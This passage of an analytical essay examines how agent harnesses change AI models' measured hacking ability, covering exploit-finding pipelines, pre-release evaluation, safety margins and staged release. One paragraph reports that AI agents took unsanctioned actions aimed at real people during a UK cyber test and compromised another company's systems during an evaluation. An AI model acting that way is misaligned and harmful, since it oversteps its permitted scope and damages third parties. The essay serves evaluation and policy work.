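The 42 percent isn't much use for predicting the effect of a swap. A company that already has the new harness should expect the new model to find four times as many flaws, while a company with the old harness should expect it to find twice as many. Mozilla's figures correspond only to the 20 and the 240, leaving the other two cells blank. The same twelvefold rise could have come from a model that multiplied the number of flaws found in Mozilla's harness by 2 or by 10.

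### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

A comparison in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, fills in one more cell. The paper describes an autonomous pipeline that looks for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. "Scout" and "analyst" agents search for flaws, and later stages validate each one, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch.

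In one run with OpenAI's cyber model, the pipeline validated and generated patches for 948 flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges developers, which Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026) puts at roughly $1,280 per flaw. The run also produced working demonstrations of 219 information leaks, according to Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*.

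The model was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI has so far released only to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), a summary of the launch announcement, reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and developed working exploits (ways to abuse a flaw) for 948 of them. That is 5.7 times as many exploits as an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which developed 166 in the same research harness.

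Because the harness stayed the same, this comparison is better evidence about the effect of a model swap than the Firefox totals. The model's share of the 5.7-fold difference still depends on the other conditions. The newer model's run cost $1.2 million, and if GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller budget, some of the extra exploits came from extra searching. Spending is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because searches usually find the easy flaws first. A model only as good as GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore need more than 5.7 times the budget to find 5.7 times as many exploits.

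The dates probably differed too. Fikar writes that the new search took place in October and compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol's results from July. Kernel developers had fixed flaws between the two, which would have left GPT-6 Cyber with fewer to find and made the figure of 5.7 an underestimate. New code written since July would have had the opposite effect.

Finding the flaws is part of the pipeline's job, so each model's total depends on where its agents looked and what they noticed, as well as on how many of those flaws it could exploit. The total is useful for estimating how a release would affect a whole pipeline, but it combines several skills.

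The two models also differ in their training. The new model is a security-tuned version of the general model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. The Linux comparison uses Sol rather than GPT-5.6 Cyber, the security version of the older generation. The 5.7 therefore reflects both a newer generation and specialised training, and an organisation already using GPT-5.6 Cyber should expect a smaller gain.

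Other tests of the same model families give smaller ratios. On ExploitGym, an OpenAI test in which the model must exploit a vulnerability it has been told about, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1 percent, a ratio of 1.5. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security lab Irregular, compares the general models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same sets of challenges. The average success rate on one set, CyScenarioBench, rose from 27 percent with Sol to 59 percent with Astra. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws, success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest class, "Elite". The other ratios in this comparison range from 2 to 4.5.

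Apart from specialised training, the Linux ratio is probably higher for two reasons. First, a model that starts at 32 percent can at most triple its score, while the kernel evidently had hundreds more flaws to find. Second, improvements multiply when one stage feeds the next. If a new model were 1.8 times as good at finding flaws, at confirming them and at exploiting the confirmed ones, its final count would be 1.8³ = 5.8 times as high. Mozilla's engineers saw something similar when Mythos Preview improved several stages of their pipeline together.

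A full two-by-two experiment on this scale would cost about $4.8 million if every cell cost as much as the October run, which may be why nobody has published one. Running the same design on a random sample of kernel files would be much cheaper and still show whether the model's advantage depends on the harness.

### Studies that change the harness

Academic studies have varied the harness more systematically, on smaller tasks. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, which tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The first harness was a plain loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a full plan before starting. Starace registered the hypotheses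 in advance and gave each combination of model and harness three attempts at 139 questions.

The largest effect was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of the two levels, where it scored 28 percentage points higher with the best harness than with the worst. That gap excludes runs interrupted by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Neither figure is clearly right. Counting the interrupted runs as failures penalises the harness for a fault in the connection to the model's supplier, but excluding them may favour the more elaborate harnesses if the defect tended to hit long, difficult runs.

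The plain loop also gave the model a web browser that it had to operate step by step, while the other two harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus did worst in the plain loop, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised the work. The study is strong evidence that a harness can change a score by more than 10 points, but weaker evidence about which part of the harness caused the change.

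A bigger gap appears in results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests models in more than one harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites HAL's results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of real software bugs for agents to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in SWE-Agent, a harness for programming, and 34 percent in HAL's generalist harness. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 46 percent in SWE-Agent and 12 percent in the generalist harness.

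Both models lost 34 points, so Claude led GPT-5 by 22 points in either harness. But the ratio changed, since Claude fixed about 1.5 times as many bugs as GPT-5 in one harness and 2.8 times as many in the other. Whether a model and a harness interact can therefore depend on whether we measure the gap in points or as a ratio. For a company that counts finished fixes, the ratio is often more useful.

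*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested each of ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Programs rather than models checked the finished files. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that the researchers ran on their own machines, the difference was 39.2 points.

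The study measures how well a particular model and harness suit each other by comparing their score with what their averages would predict. If Q is the score of model m in harness h, and a dot stands for an average over all models or all harnesses, the interaction is

I(m,h) = Q(m,h) − Q(m,·) − Q(·,h) + Q(·,·).

Kimi-K3 averaged 66.0 across all harnesses, and the harness Claude Code averaged 65.9 across all models, compared with an overall average of 65.0. If their effects simply added, the two together would have scored about 67. They scored 60.0, so their interaction is about −7. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so small interactions may be due to chance.

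*Finding the Right Fit* reports large interactions between model and harness. It tested five models in each of four harnesses on three sets of tasks, and added two pairings of a model with its own developer's harness. Its Terminal-Bench 4 results include this two-by-two comparison of the number of tasks solved out of 63.

| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 |

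A team that replaced Claude with GPT would solve five fewer tasks in OpenHands and nineteen more in PI. With 63 tasks and one scored run of each, luck could easily produce a five-task lead but is unlikely to produce a nineteen-task one. The data are therefore stronger evidence that GPT's advantage depends on the harness than that Claude is actually better in OpenHands.

Going from Claude in OpenHands to GPT in PI adds only two tasks, but averaging over both orders attributes seven tasks to the new model and minus five to the new harness, so the model's share of the gain is 350 percent. When the interaction between model and harness is strong enough to reverse a ranking, a single share for the model is no longer useful, and it is better to report the results for all four model-harness pairs.

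### Why some rankings hold and others reverse

Other studies found that harnesses made little difference to which model performed best. Ndzomga (2026), whose work Starace summarises, evaluated 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the harness made a model's exact score harder to predict, but the models' ranking stayed stable. *Finding the Right Fit* cites two more studies. The ALE-Claw analysis found larger differences between models than between harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect* found only small changes in success rates, even though the amount of text agents processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

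Much of the disagreement comes from how far apart the models are. A harness that moves scores by five or ten points can reorder models that are two points apart, but not models that are thirty points apart. Harness-Bench contains both cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model on average, came first in six of the seven harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a crowded middle group, came second in one harness and eighth in another. A study with 70 configurations probably includes many pairs that are far apart, so its overall ranking can stay stable even when closely ranked models change places.

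Harness quality matters too, since three well-built harnesses may give similar scores where a good and a bad one would not. *Finding the Right Fit* reports some simple harness faults. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs on two of the task sets got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT usually set its own limits, which helps explain why it did so well with PI. Part of the 19-task gap between GPT and Claude in PI may therefore reflect a missing setting that an engineer could add in an afternoon. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and this ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text it was supposed to insert.

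Long tasks give a harness more chances to fail. Suppose each step carries a 1 percent risk of an error the agent can't recover from. A 10-step task then succeeds 90 percent of the time and a 200-step task 13 percent. A better harness that halves the risk raises the success rate by 5 percentage points on the short task and 23 on the long one. The GAIA results fit this pattern only in part. When interrupted runs are excluded, the gap between harnesses for Opus was 3 points on the easier level and 28 on the harder one, but when those runs are counted as failures, the gaps were 13 and 14 points.

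Training can also tie a model to a harness. Developers now train models inside a harness, and the model may learn that harness's particular tools and error messages. *Finding the Right Fit* cites research in which agents trained in a minimal harness got much worse when their tools changed. It also cites Polar, a method for training a model through an existing harness. Polar raised one model's score by 22.6 points in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness from the model's own developer.

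But a developer's own harness isn't always the best choice. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude did best in Claude Code on two of the three task sets, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.94 points lower there than in OpenHands. Codex was not GPT's best harness on any of the three sets. Kimi K3 did best on all three in openJiuwen, which another organisation makes. openJiuwen lets a model continue when it hits its output limit in mid-thought, whereas the PI harness ends the run.

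Researchers also disagree about whether stronger models depend less on their harness. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. Starace had predicted the same pattern but found the opposite among Anthropic's models on the harder GAIA questions, where Opus gained the most from the more structured harnesses once the interrupted runs were excluded. One explanation is that strong models can manage routine work without help, but only they can use a sophisticated harness on hard work. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but if it is right, a release would have its most uneven effects on the hardest tasks.

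### Whether the system matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues conclude more strongly from the harness studies that, for long tasks and the best current models, the harness often determines performance more than the model does. The model receives only the text that the harness passes to it, and gets information about its mistakes only if the harness includes it. In their view, a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but doesn't improve what happens after a mistake.

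They test the idea by splitting the variance of scores, or how widely they spread, into differences between models' averages, differences between harnesses' averages, and the interaction between model and harness. They predict that the harness and interaction parts together exceed the model part. As evidence, they cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code.

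The result depends heavily on which models are compared. When the calculation is applied to the eight Harness-Bench models that ran on their suppliers' services, the models account for about 31 percent of the variance, the harnesses for 28 percent and the interaction, which here includes chance, for 41 percent. This supports Zhang and colleagues. But adding a single weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, raises the models' share to about 71 percent. Comparing only six leading models from the same year makes the models' share smaller because they perform similarly.

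Zhang and colleagues accept this limit, since they exclude cases where one model is dramatically more capable than the others. Those cases matter most for sudden effects. When a release multiplies a pipeline's results by four or five, the old and new models are far apart in capability, so a finding about evenly matched models has little bearing on it.

Their claim about recovering from mistakes also needs some qualification. In a sample of matched runs, *Finding the Right Fit* recorded how agents responded to 192 errors. In 180 cases the model itself began the response, and the harness only had to pass on the error in a usable form.

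The same argument is popular in security. Cloudflare treats models as interchangeable components and advises other companies to do the same. AISLE, a company that finds vulnerabilities with AI, tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had presented as discoveries of Mythos Preview. When given the relevant pieces of code, many of these models could recognise the problem. AISLE concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system built around the model.

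AISLE's test shows that recognising a flaw in a short piece of code doesn't require the strongest model. The test leaves out the search, because someone had already picked the right piece of code out of a large program. A model that searches a whole program also has to avoid flagging code that is fine. Suppose 20 of 6,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a small model flags 90 percent of the flawed files and 10 percent of the sound ones. It would flag 18 flawed files and 598 sound ones.

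AISLE could fairly answer that a good harness would handle this, since an automatic check could discard most of the 598 at little cost. Where such a check exists, a cheap model that looks at every file may find more per dollar than an expensive one that looks at a few. But the check needs a test case that triggers the flaw, and a person or a model has to write it. In Cloudflare's tests, Mythos Preview differed most from other models in writing these test cases. OpenAI's comparison is consistent with this, since one model produced 166 working exploits and another produced 948 in the same harness.

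A harness may explain most of a pipeline's total output without explaining the change on release day, if nobody has altered the harness. In the invented company, the harness received 58 percent of the credit for the full improvement. But with the new harness already in place, swapping the model raised the count from 60 flaws to 240, while the same swap in the old harness would have added only 20. Evidence that harnesses matter is therefore often a reason to expect a new model to have larger effects at organisations with good harnesses. The exception is when the new model and the harness fit poorly, which a team can check for by running both the old and new models on a few dozen past jobs before it switches.

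## Testing a model before release with the harnesses users run

A developer that tests a new model only in its own harness can badly underestimate what customers will do with it. GPT-5, released in August 2025 and now several generations old, is an early example. OpenAI published a system card, a report on its safety tests, with the release. It found GPT-5 about level with an earlier model, o3, on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles where the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 also failed to complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

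About a week later, XBOW, a company whose agents test websites by trying to break into them, published a very different result. When it put GPT-5 into its existing agent, the pass rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55 to 79 percent, according to de Moor and Ziegler's *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (2025). XBOW also repeated a run from the week before on live websites from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many sites in the same time.

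XBOW sells this agent, so it benefits if people believe that a model performs better inside it. XBOW compared GPT-5 with a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, whereas OpenAI had compared it with o3. De Moor and Ziegler call the mix their best engine until then and write that they "didn't get much joy out of o3", so GPT-5's lead over o3 in XBOW's agent was probably at least as large as its 24-point lead over the mix.

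Extra attempts are also unlikely to explain the gap, since OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 tries. The choice of tasks probably explains more. OpenAI's challenges included cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs, while XBOW tests websites. The same system card reports that Pattern Labs, an outside lab now called Irregular, did find GPT-5 better than o3 on the lab's own challenges. GPT-5 solved 8 of the 14 medium challenges and none of the 4 hard ones, and Irregular concluded that it was not a dependable offensive tool. Neither OpenAI nor XBOW published an experiment that ran both sets of tasks with both harnesses, which would separate the effect of the tasks from that of the harness.

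OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds, because a better harness or better elicitation could raise them substantially. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make, with prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI may have been able to do more of it. The system card reports that the smaller GPT-5 mini did better than the main model on the simulated networks, probably because the main model's runs were typically shorter. XBOW's result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's, but readers of the system card could not have known how far above the lower bound a prepared company would get within about a week.

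### Choosing and running the harnesses

An evaluator can reduce such surprises by listing the harnesses that people already use and testing the new model in them. The developer's records show which customers run many automated jobs, and public code repositories show which open-source harnesses are popular. The developer usually has to ask users about private harnesses.

Nobody can test every harness, so the evaluator picks a few based on how much of the model's use goes through each one and how much harm it could do. A security agent with 200 users may matter more, if it can break into a website unsupervised, than a general coding agent with millions of users who mostly do nothing dangerous with it. A reasonable selection would include the most popular harness, the strongest security agent that anyone can download, and at least one good private agent.

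The tests should allow as many attempts and as much spending as real users would, because XBOW's later work shows that these limits can change which model does best. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Claude Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 when XBOW's agents could take up to 80 actions per case. But Anthropic had said Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and when XBOW compared models at equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, and giving a cheaper model more time often worked better. A government worried about a well-funded attacker still needs to know what the stronger model can do on a very large budget.

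The old model has to run in each harness alongside the new one, because the tests may have changed since its score was last reported. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives Sol's result on FrontierCyber as 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10 percent. When Irregular later tested GPT-6 Astra, it compared both models on the same version of the set. Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges, or 15 percent, and Astra solved 86, which is 2.5 times as many. Comparing Astra's rate with Sol's rate in the earlier report would have given a ratio of 3.9.

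Someone then has to read the failed runs, because many failures are weak evidence of what the model can do. In its guidelines, the research non-profit METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if a small, general fix would remove it, for example when the harness cuts off part of the instructions or the agent gives up with most of its budget left. METR recommends that evaluators fix these failures and rerun the task, or count it as solved. GPT-5's short runs on the simulated networks would count as spurious failures if the model gave up early.

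When a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, there is no obvious fix. METR advises evaluators to try to improve such weaknesses on a separate set of practice tasks, so that they don't fit the harness to the test, and then to accept any such failures that remain in the real test. METR based this advice on experience and had not yet run a full evaluation this way, so it calls the advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

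The evaluator should publish the score from every harness. An average would hide the strongest result, which matters most for misuse, and the maximum alone would overstate the performance most customers will see. Finally, the evaluator adds a safety margin for harnesses it did not test and for later improvements. In a companion report on the size of that margin, METR (2024) notes that these improvements may come from the developer before its next evaluation or from outsiders, especially if someone steals the model.

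### An example with a threshold

Suppose a developer will release a model to everyone only if it solves fewer than 30 percent of 200 hard security tasks. Otherwise, only approved customers get it. These invented results compare the old and new models in four harnesses.

| Harness | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 8% | 12% |
| Popular coding agent | 11% | 18% |
| Open-source security agent | 13% | 27% |
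| Private security agent | 16% | 34% |

The simple loop only runs the model's commands and returns the output, so it comes closest to testing the model alone. The new model is a modest improvement by this test and passes easily, but it fails when tested in the private security agent.

If the developer doesn't have access to the private agent, its highest score would be 27 percent, just under the threshold, and the decision would depend on the margin. The developer could set the margin by comparing earlier models' best scores before release with the best scores anyone reached in the six months after. Suppose that for its last three models, the scores rose from 15 to 21 percent, from 20 to 26 and from 24 to 31.

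Adding a fixed number of points works badly near 0 or 100 percent, so it is better to work with odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds for the three models rose by factors of about 1.5, 1.4 and 1.4. Using the largest, the developer calculates

0.27 / 0.73 ≈ 0.37, then 0.37 × 1.5 ≈ 0.55, then 0.55 / 1.55 ≈ 36 percent.

This is over the threshold, so the model should go only to approved customers. The private agent's 34 percent would have led to the same decision. Sampling error is another reason for caution, because a measured 27 percent on 200 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 33 percent.

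The same margin would not have corrected the result from the simple loop, where it raises 12 percent to only 17. Multiplying the odds of success by 1.5 allows for harnesses somewhat better than the best one tested, but the gap between a poor harness and a good one can be much larger. Starace cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot, a 3.3-fold increase in its odds of success. A developer that tests only in a simple loop therefore needs a much larger margin, and has little evidence for choosing one.

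### Getting access to private harnesses

The most direct way for a developer to test a model with a private harness is to give the harness's owner the model before release. By 2026 XBOW was getting early access from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its benchmark for these tests consists of open-source applications frozen at versions with known vulnerabilities. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that XBOW's agent missed 40 percent of the vulnerabilities with GPT-5, 18 percent with Opus 4.6 and 10 percent with GPT-5.5. In 2025 XBOW had reported a pass rate of 79 percent for GPT-5, which is a miss rate of only 21 percent, so it must have changed the benchmark since then.

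If Opus 4.6's 18 percent miss rate also holds in the Mythos Preview test, a 42 percent reduction means that Mythos Preview missed about 10 percent, the same as GPT-5.5 on this one task and harness. At the time, Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.5 generally.

XBOW also found that taking away access to the running website hurt performance more than taking away the source code, even though all the flaws in its benchmark are visible in the code. A test on source code alone would have missed this. Many flaws on real sites come from how the owner has configured the site, which the code doesn't reveal, so access to the running site probably matters even more outside the benchmark.

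Early access takes a lot of the partner's skilled staff time. XBOW put ten people on Mythos Preview. The partner's harness stays private, but the developer has to trust an outside company with an unreleased model, and the public may have to wait for the results. Anthropic invited XBOW about two months before XBOW could publish its findings on 12 May. Early access also doesn't guarantee quick deployment. On 3 June, XBOW announced that GPT-5.5 was part of its product, almost six weeks after reporting its test results (Ford, 2026, *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*).

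Testing partners have a conflict of interest, because the developer chooses them and they want to be chosen again. XBOW did publish some unflattering results, however. When it asked models to judge whether a script was safe to run on a customer's site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent for the older Opus 4.6. Publishing such results makes the evaluation more credible as a test of the model. The evaluation is less credible about the harness, because XBOW concludes that even an excellent model needs a platform like the one it sells.

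Evaluators can instead build an equivalent harness themselves, so that the original's owner doesn't have to reveal anything. This may not take many engineers. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its study of task length. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin also trained its models further, so a better harness was only part of the reason, and the claim comes from a company that sells such agents.

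It is hard to know whether a home-made equivalent of a private harness is as good as the original. An evaluator can check by running an older, public model in it and comparing the result with the one the original's owner has published for that model. Evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Commercial evaluators depend on developers for access and often for income. Government institutes don't need the income, but they still need developers' cooperation where testing is voluntary.

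The easiest option for the developer is to let users run the test. An evaluator sends a fixed set of tasks to an organisation, which runs them in its own harness and returns only the scores. This keeps the harness secret but reveals the tasks, which lose their value once people start tuning their agents on them. The organisation also scores its own results, and it may want a high score to advertise, or a low one if a high score would lead the developer to restrict a model the organisation relies on.

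For the few most dangerous harnesses, it seems best for the owner to run the harness and for an independent evaluator to supply the tasks, score the answers and read a random sample of the logs. Splitting the work this way gives each of them less room to influence the result.

Any realistic test of hacking ability risks real damage. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through 122 attempts on simulated corporate networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts, some of them aimed at real people. In a separate incident, agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Isolating an agent reduces the danger but may remove the live access that made XBOW's agent so effective. Before releasing GPT-6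 Astra, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to the outside groups running its higher-risk tests.

### What developers and testers do now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework. OpenAI explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore applies to the model together with a capable harness, which is a clear improvement on how OpenAI rated GPT-5.

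OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen material about those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. It also had experts direct the model against a browser and an operating system with strong defences. The published benchmark results are for the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, and customers with the default version would face more safeguards.

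Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do, since users may find ways around them. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way too. A release decision also needs results from the same harness with safeguards on, because the difference shows how much depends on the safeguards working.

Even a recent description of a model can understate what it does in a strong harness. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and "pieces of exploits" but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. In OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the same model developed 166 working exploits. These findings are compatible because the exploits take over a machine from an existing account, which is only part of an attack. But few readers of OpenAI's description would have expected the model to develop 166 complete exploits.

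AISI deliberately limits models to a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in its main series of short cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. For its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through step by step, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more.

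The ranges are more realistic than isolated puzzles, but AISI notes that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These omissions make an attack easier than it would be on a well-defended network. A limited harness makes the attack harder, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The number of attempts is also small. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack called The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, but far too few to measure the difference between two good harnesses.

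### What the EU's rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring tests in users' harnesses. Signing it is voluntary, but providers who don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The Act's obligations for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

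The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign it to put at least as much effort into eliciting the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it could. Their elicitation must also match the model's expected use, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use covers products the developer is planning. It also covers existing products that run similar models, if the developer knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of the new model.

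Under a fair reading, this rule would have covered XBOW's agent in 2025 if OpenAI had known about it. The rule's weakness is that it covers only harnesses the developer knows about, so a developer that never asks its customers about their harnesses has less to test. Regulators could close this gap by asking developers how they looked for the harnesses their customers use.

Developers must also add a safety margin to account for weak elicitation and improvements after the test, but the Code does not specify its size. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It requires independent outside evaluators unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

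That last exemption depends partly on quick benchmarks, so it could repeat the problem with GPT-5. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of both general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. GPT-5 was better than o3 at programming, so it would probably have scored too high on the general tests to qualify. Judging by OpenAI's capture-the-flag results, however, it would have passed the cyber tests.

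It is harder to tell how well developers follow these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with what the Code requires. For example, it notes flexible token limits in Anthropic's cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A report that a developer adjusted its harness or budget is useful, but it doesn't establish that the resulting setup was as strong as the ones customers run. A score from at least one named outside harness would be better evidence.

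### Whether a simple harness is enough

There is some evidence that the best models now do nearly as well in a simple harness, which would make testing in several a waste of money. In AISI's simple harness, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the main series, even with the token cap. Starace found that changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by only 4 points on the easier GAIA questions and 6 on the harder ones. XBOW's testers, who also used Mythos Preview in the general coding harness Claude Code, said the model came closer than any earlier one to finding something on its own.

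However, AISI's near-perfect scores are weak support for this view. When a model solves every task in a simple harness, a better harness can't raise its score. The scores show only that those tasks have become too easy, and AISI is building harder ones. On the ranges, where models still fail often, bigger budgets continue to help, and AISI finds that recent models benefit the most.

The small differences Starace found for GPT-5.5 are better evidence, because the model still had room to improve. But Claude Opus 4.7 varied far more between harnesses on the same questions, and Starace concludes that the gap between harnesses is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve. An evaluator cannot tell in advance whether a new model will behave like GPT-5.5 or like Opus 4.7.

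XBOW's experiment with live websites suggests a narrower version of the objection that may well be right. The improvement there came from access to the running site, which an engineer can add to a simple harness. OpenAI attributed GPT-5's weak results on the simulated networks to short runs, and a simple harness can also tell an agent to continue. If tools and budget account for most of the difference, evaluators can get most of the benefit by supplying both generously, without copying an elaborate system of cooperating agents.

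An evaluator can check whether a simple harness is enough by testing the model in a well-equipped one and in one strong private harness. If the scores are close on tasks that aren't easy with either harness, the evaluator can use the simple one for the rest of that model's tests. This takes much less testing than running every model in every harness, and it would have been enough to reveal the problem with GPT-5.

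### When to test again

A test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because people might improve the harnesses after release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a developer cannot realistically imitate everyone who might do this. It recommends forecasting improvements and repeating the elicitation under conditions at least as favourable as those users currently have.

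Under the EU Code, developers must update their risk report when something materially undermines it, such as further training, new tools, more computing power during use, or changes in how products use the model. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. When a developer deliberately changes a model that is already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

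The rule about changed models matters because versions of one model can differ a great deal. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Under the rule, a developer that relied on outside tests of the early version would have had to retest the version it was about to release.

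Six months is a long time to go without retesting for harness improvements if a company like Armadin can overtake every public benchmark in four weeks. A developer could rerun its main test each month in the latest versions of the leading harnesses, and do a full assessment whenever a score exceeds what the original margin allowed for.

Suppose the developer in the example had earlier released a model whose best score was 15 percent. Using the margin of 1.5 on the odds, the developer allowed for a rise to 21 percent, well below the threshold of 30. Three months later, a new open-source agent solves 23 percent of the tasks with the same model. This is still below the threshold, but the margin was evidently too small. Even that margin, applied to the new score, gives 31 percent, so the developer should reassess now who has access instead of waiting for someone to reach 30.

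This only works if the developer can still limit access. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep a copy, though later tests can still help the developer warn defenders. The margin before release therefore has to cover harness improvements for as long as people are likely to use the model, which could be years.

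## Planning a staged release when recipients are ready

A developer that can still limit access to a risky model can release it in stages, rather than keeping it private or giving it to everyone at once. It can expand access by user group, volume or permitted use. This lets the developer watch what a few users do before admitting more, and gives the people who will have to deal with the effects time to prepare.

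### GPT-2 and the number of users

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model followed in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* explains that the gaps between versions gave people time to study each one and discuss its consequences.

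OpenAI had less control than this schedule suggests. In August, two Brown University graduates trained and published their own copy of the largest version using about $50,000 worth of computing, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

Anyone could download each version of GPT-2, so the stages differed in how capable the model was. Developers now more often give the full model to a small group first. This keeps the first stage's effects small only if effects are roughly proportional to the number of users. That is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot whose users mostly ask for help with small tasks, but it fails when the first users are much better prepared than the rest.

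Suppose a developer first gives a model to 50 organisations with working pipelines, and each finishes 100 extra security fixes a month. Later it opens the model to 100,000 ordinary customers, who each average one extra fix every 20 months. Each group produces 5,000 extra fixes a month, so the first stage accounts for half of the effect with 0.05 percent of the users.

Counting recipients is even less informative when they can offer the model's capabilities to their own customers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 in their products and services. One approved vendor may serve thousands of companies that OpenAI never vetted.

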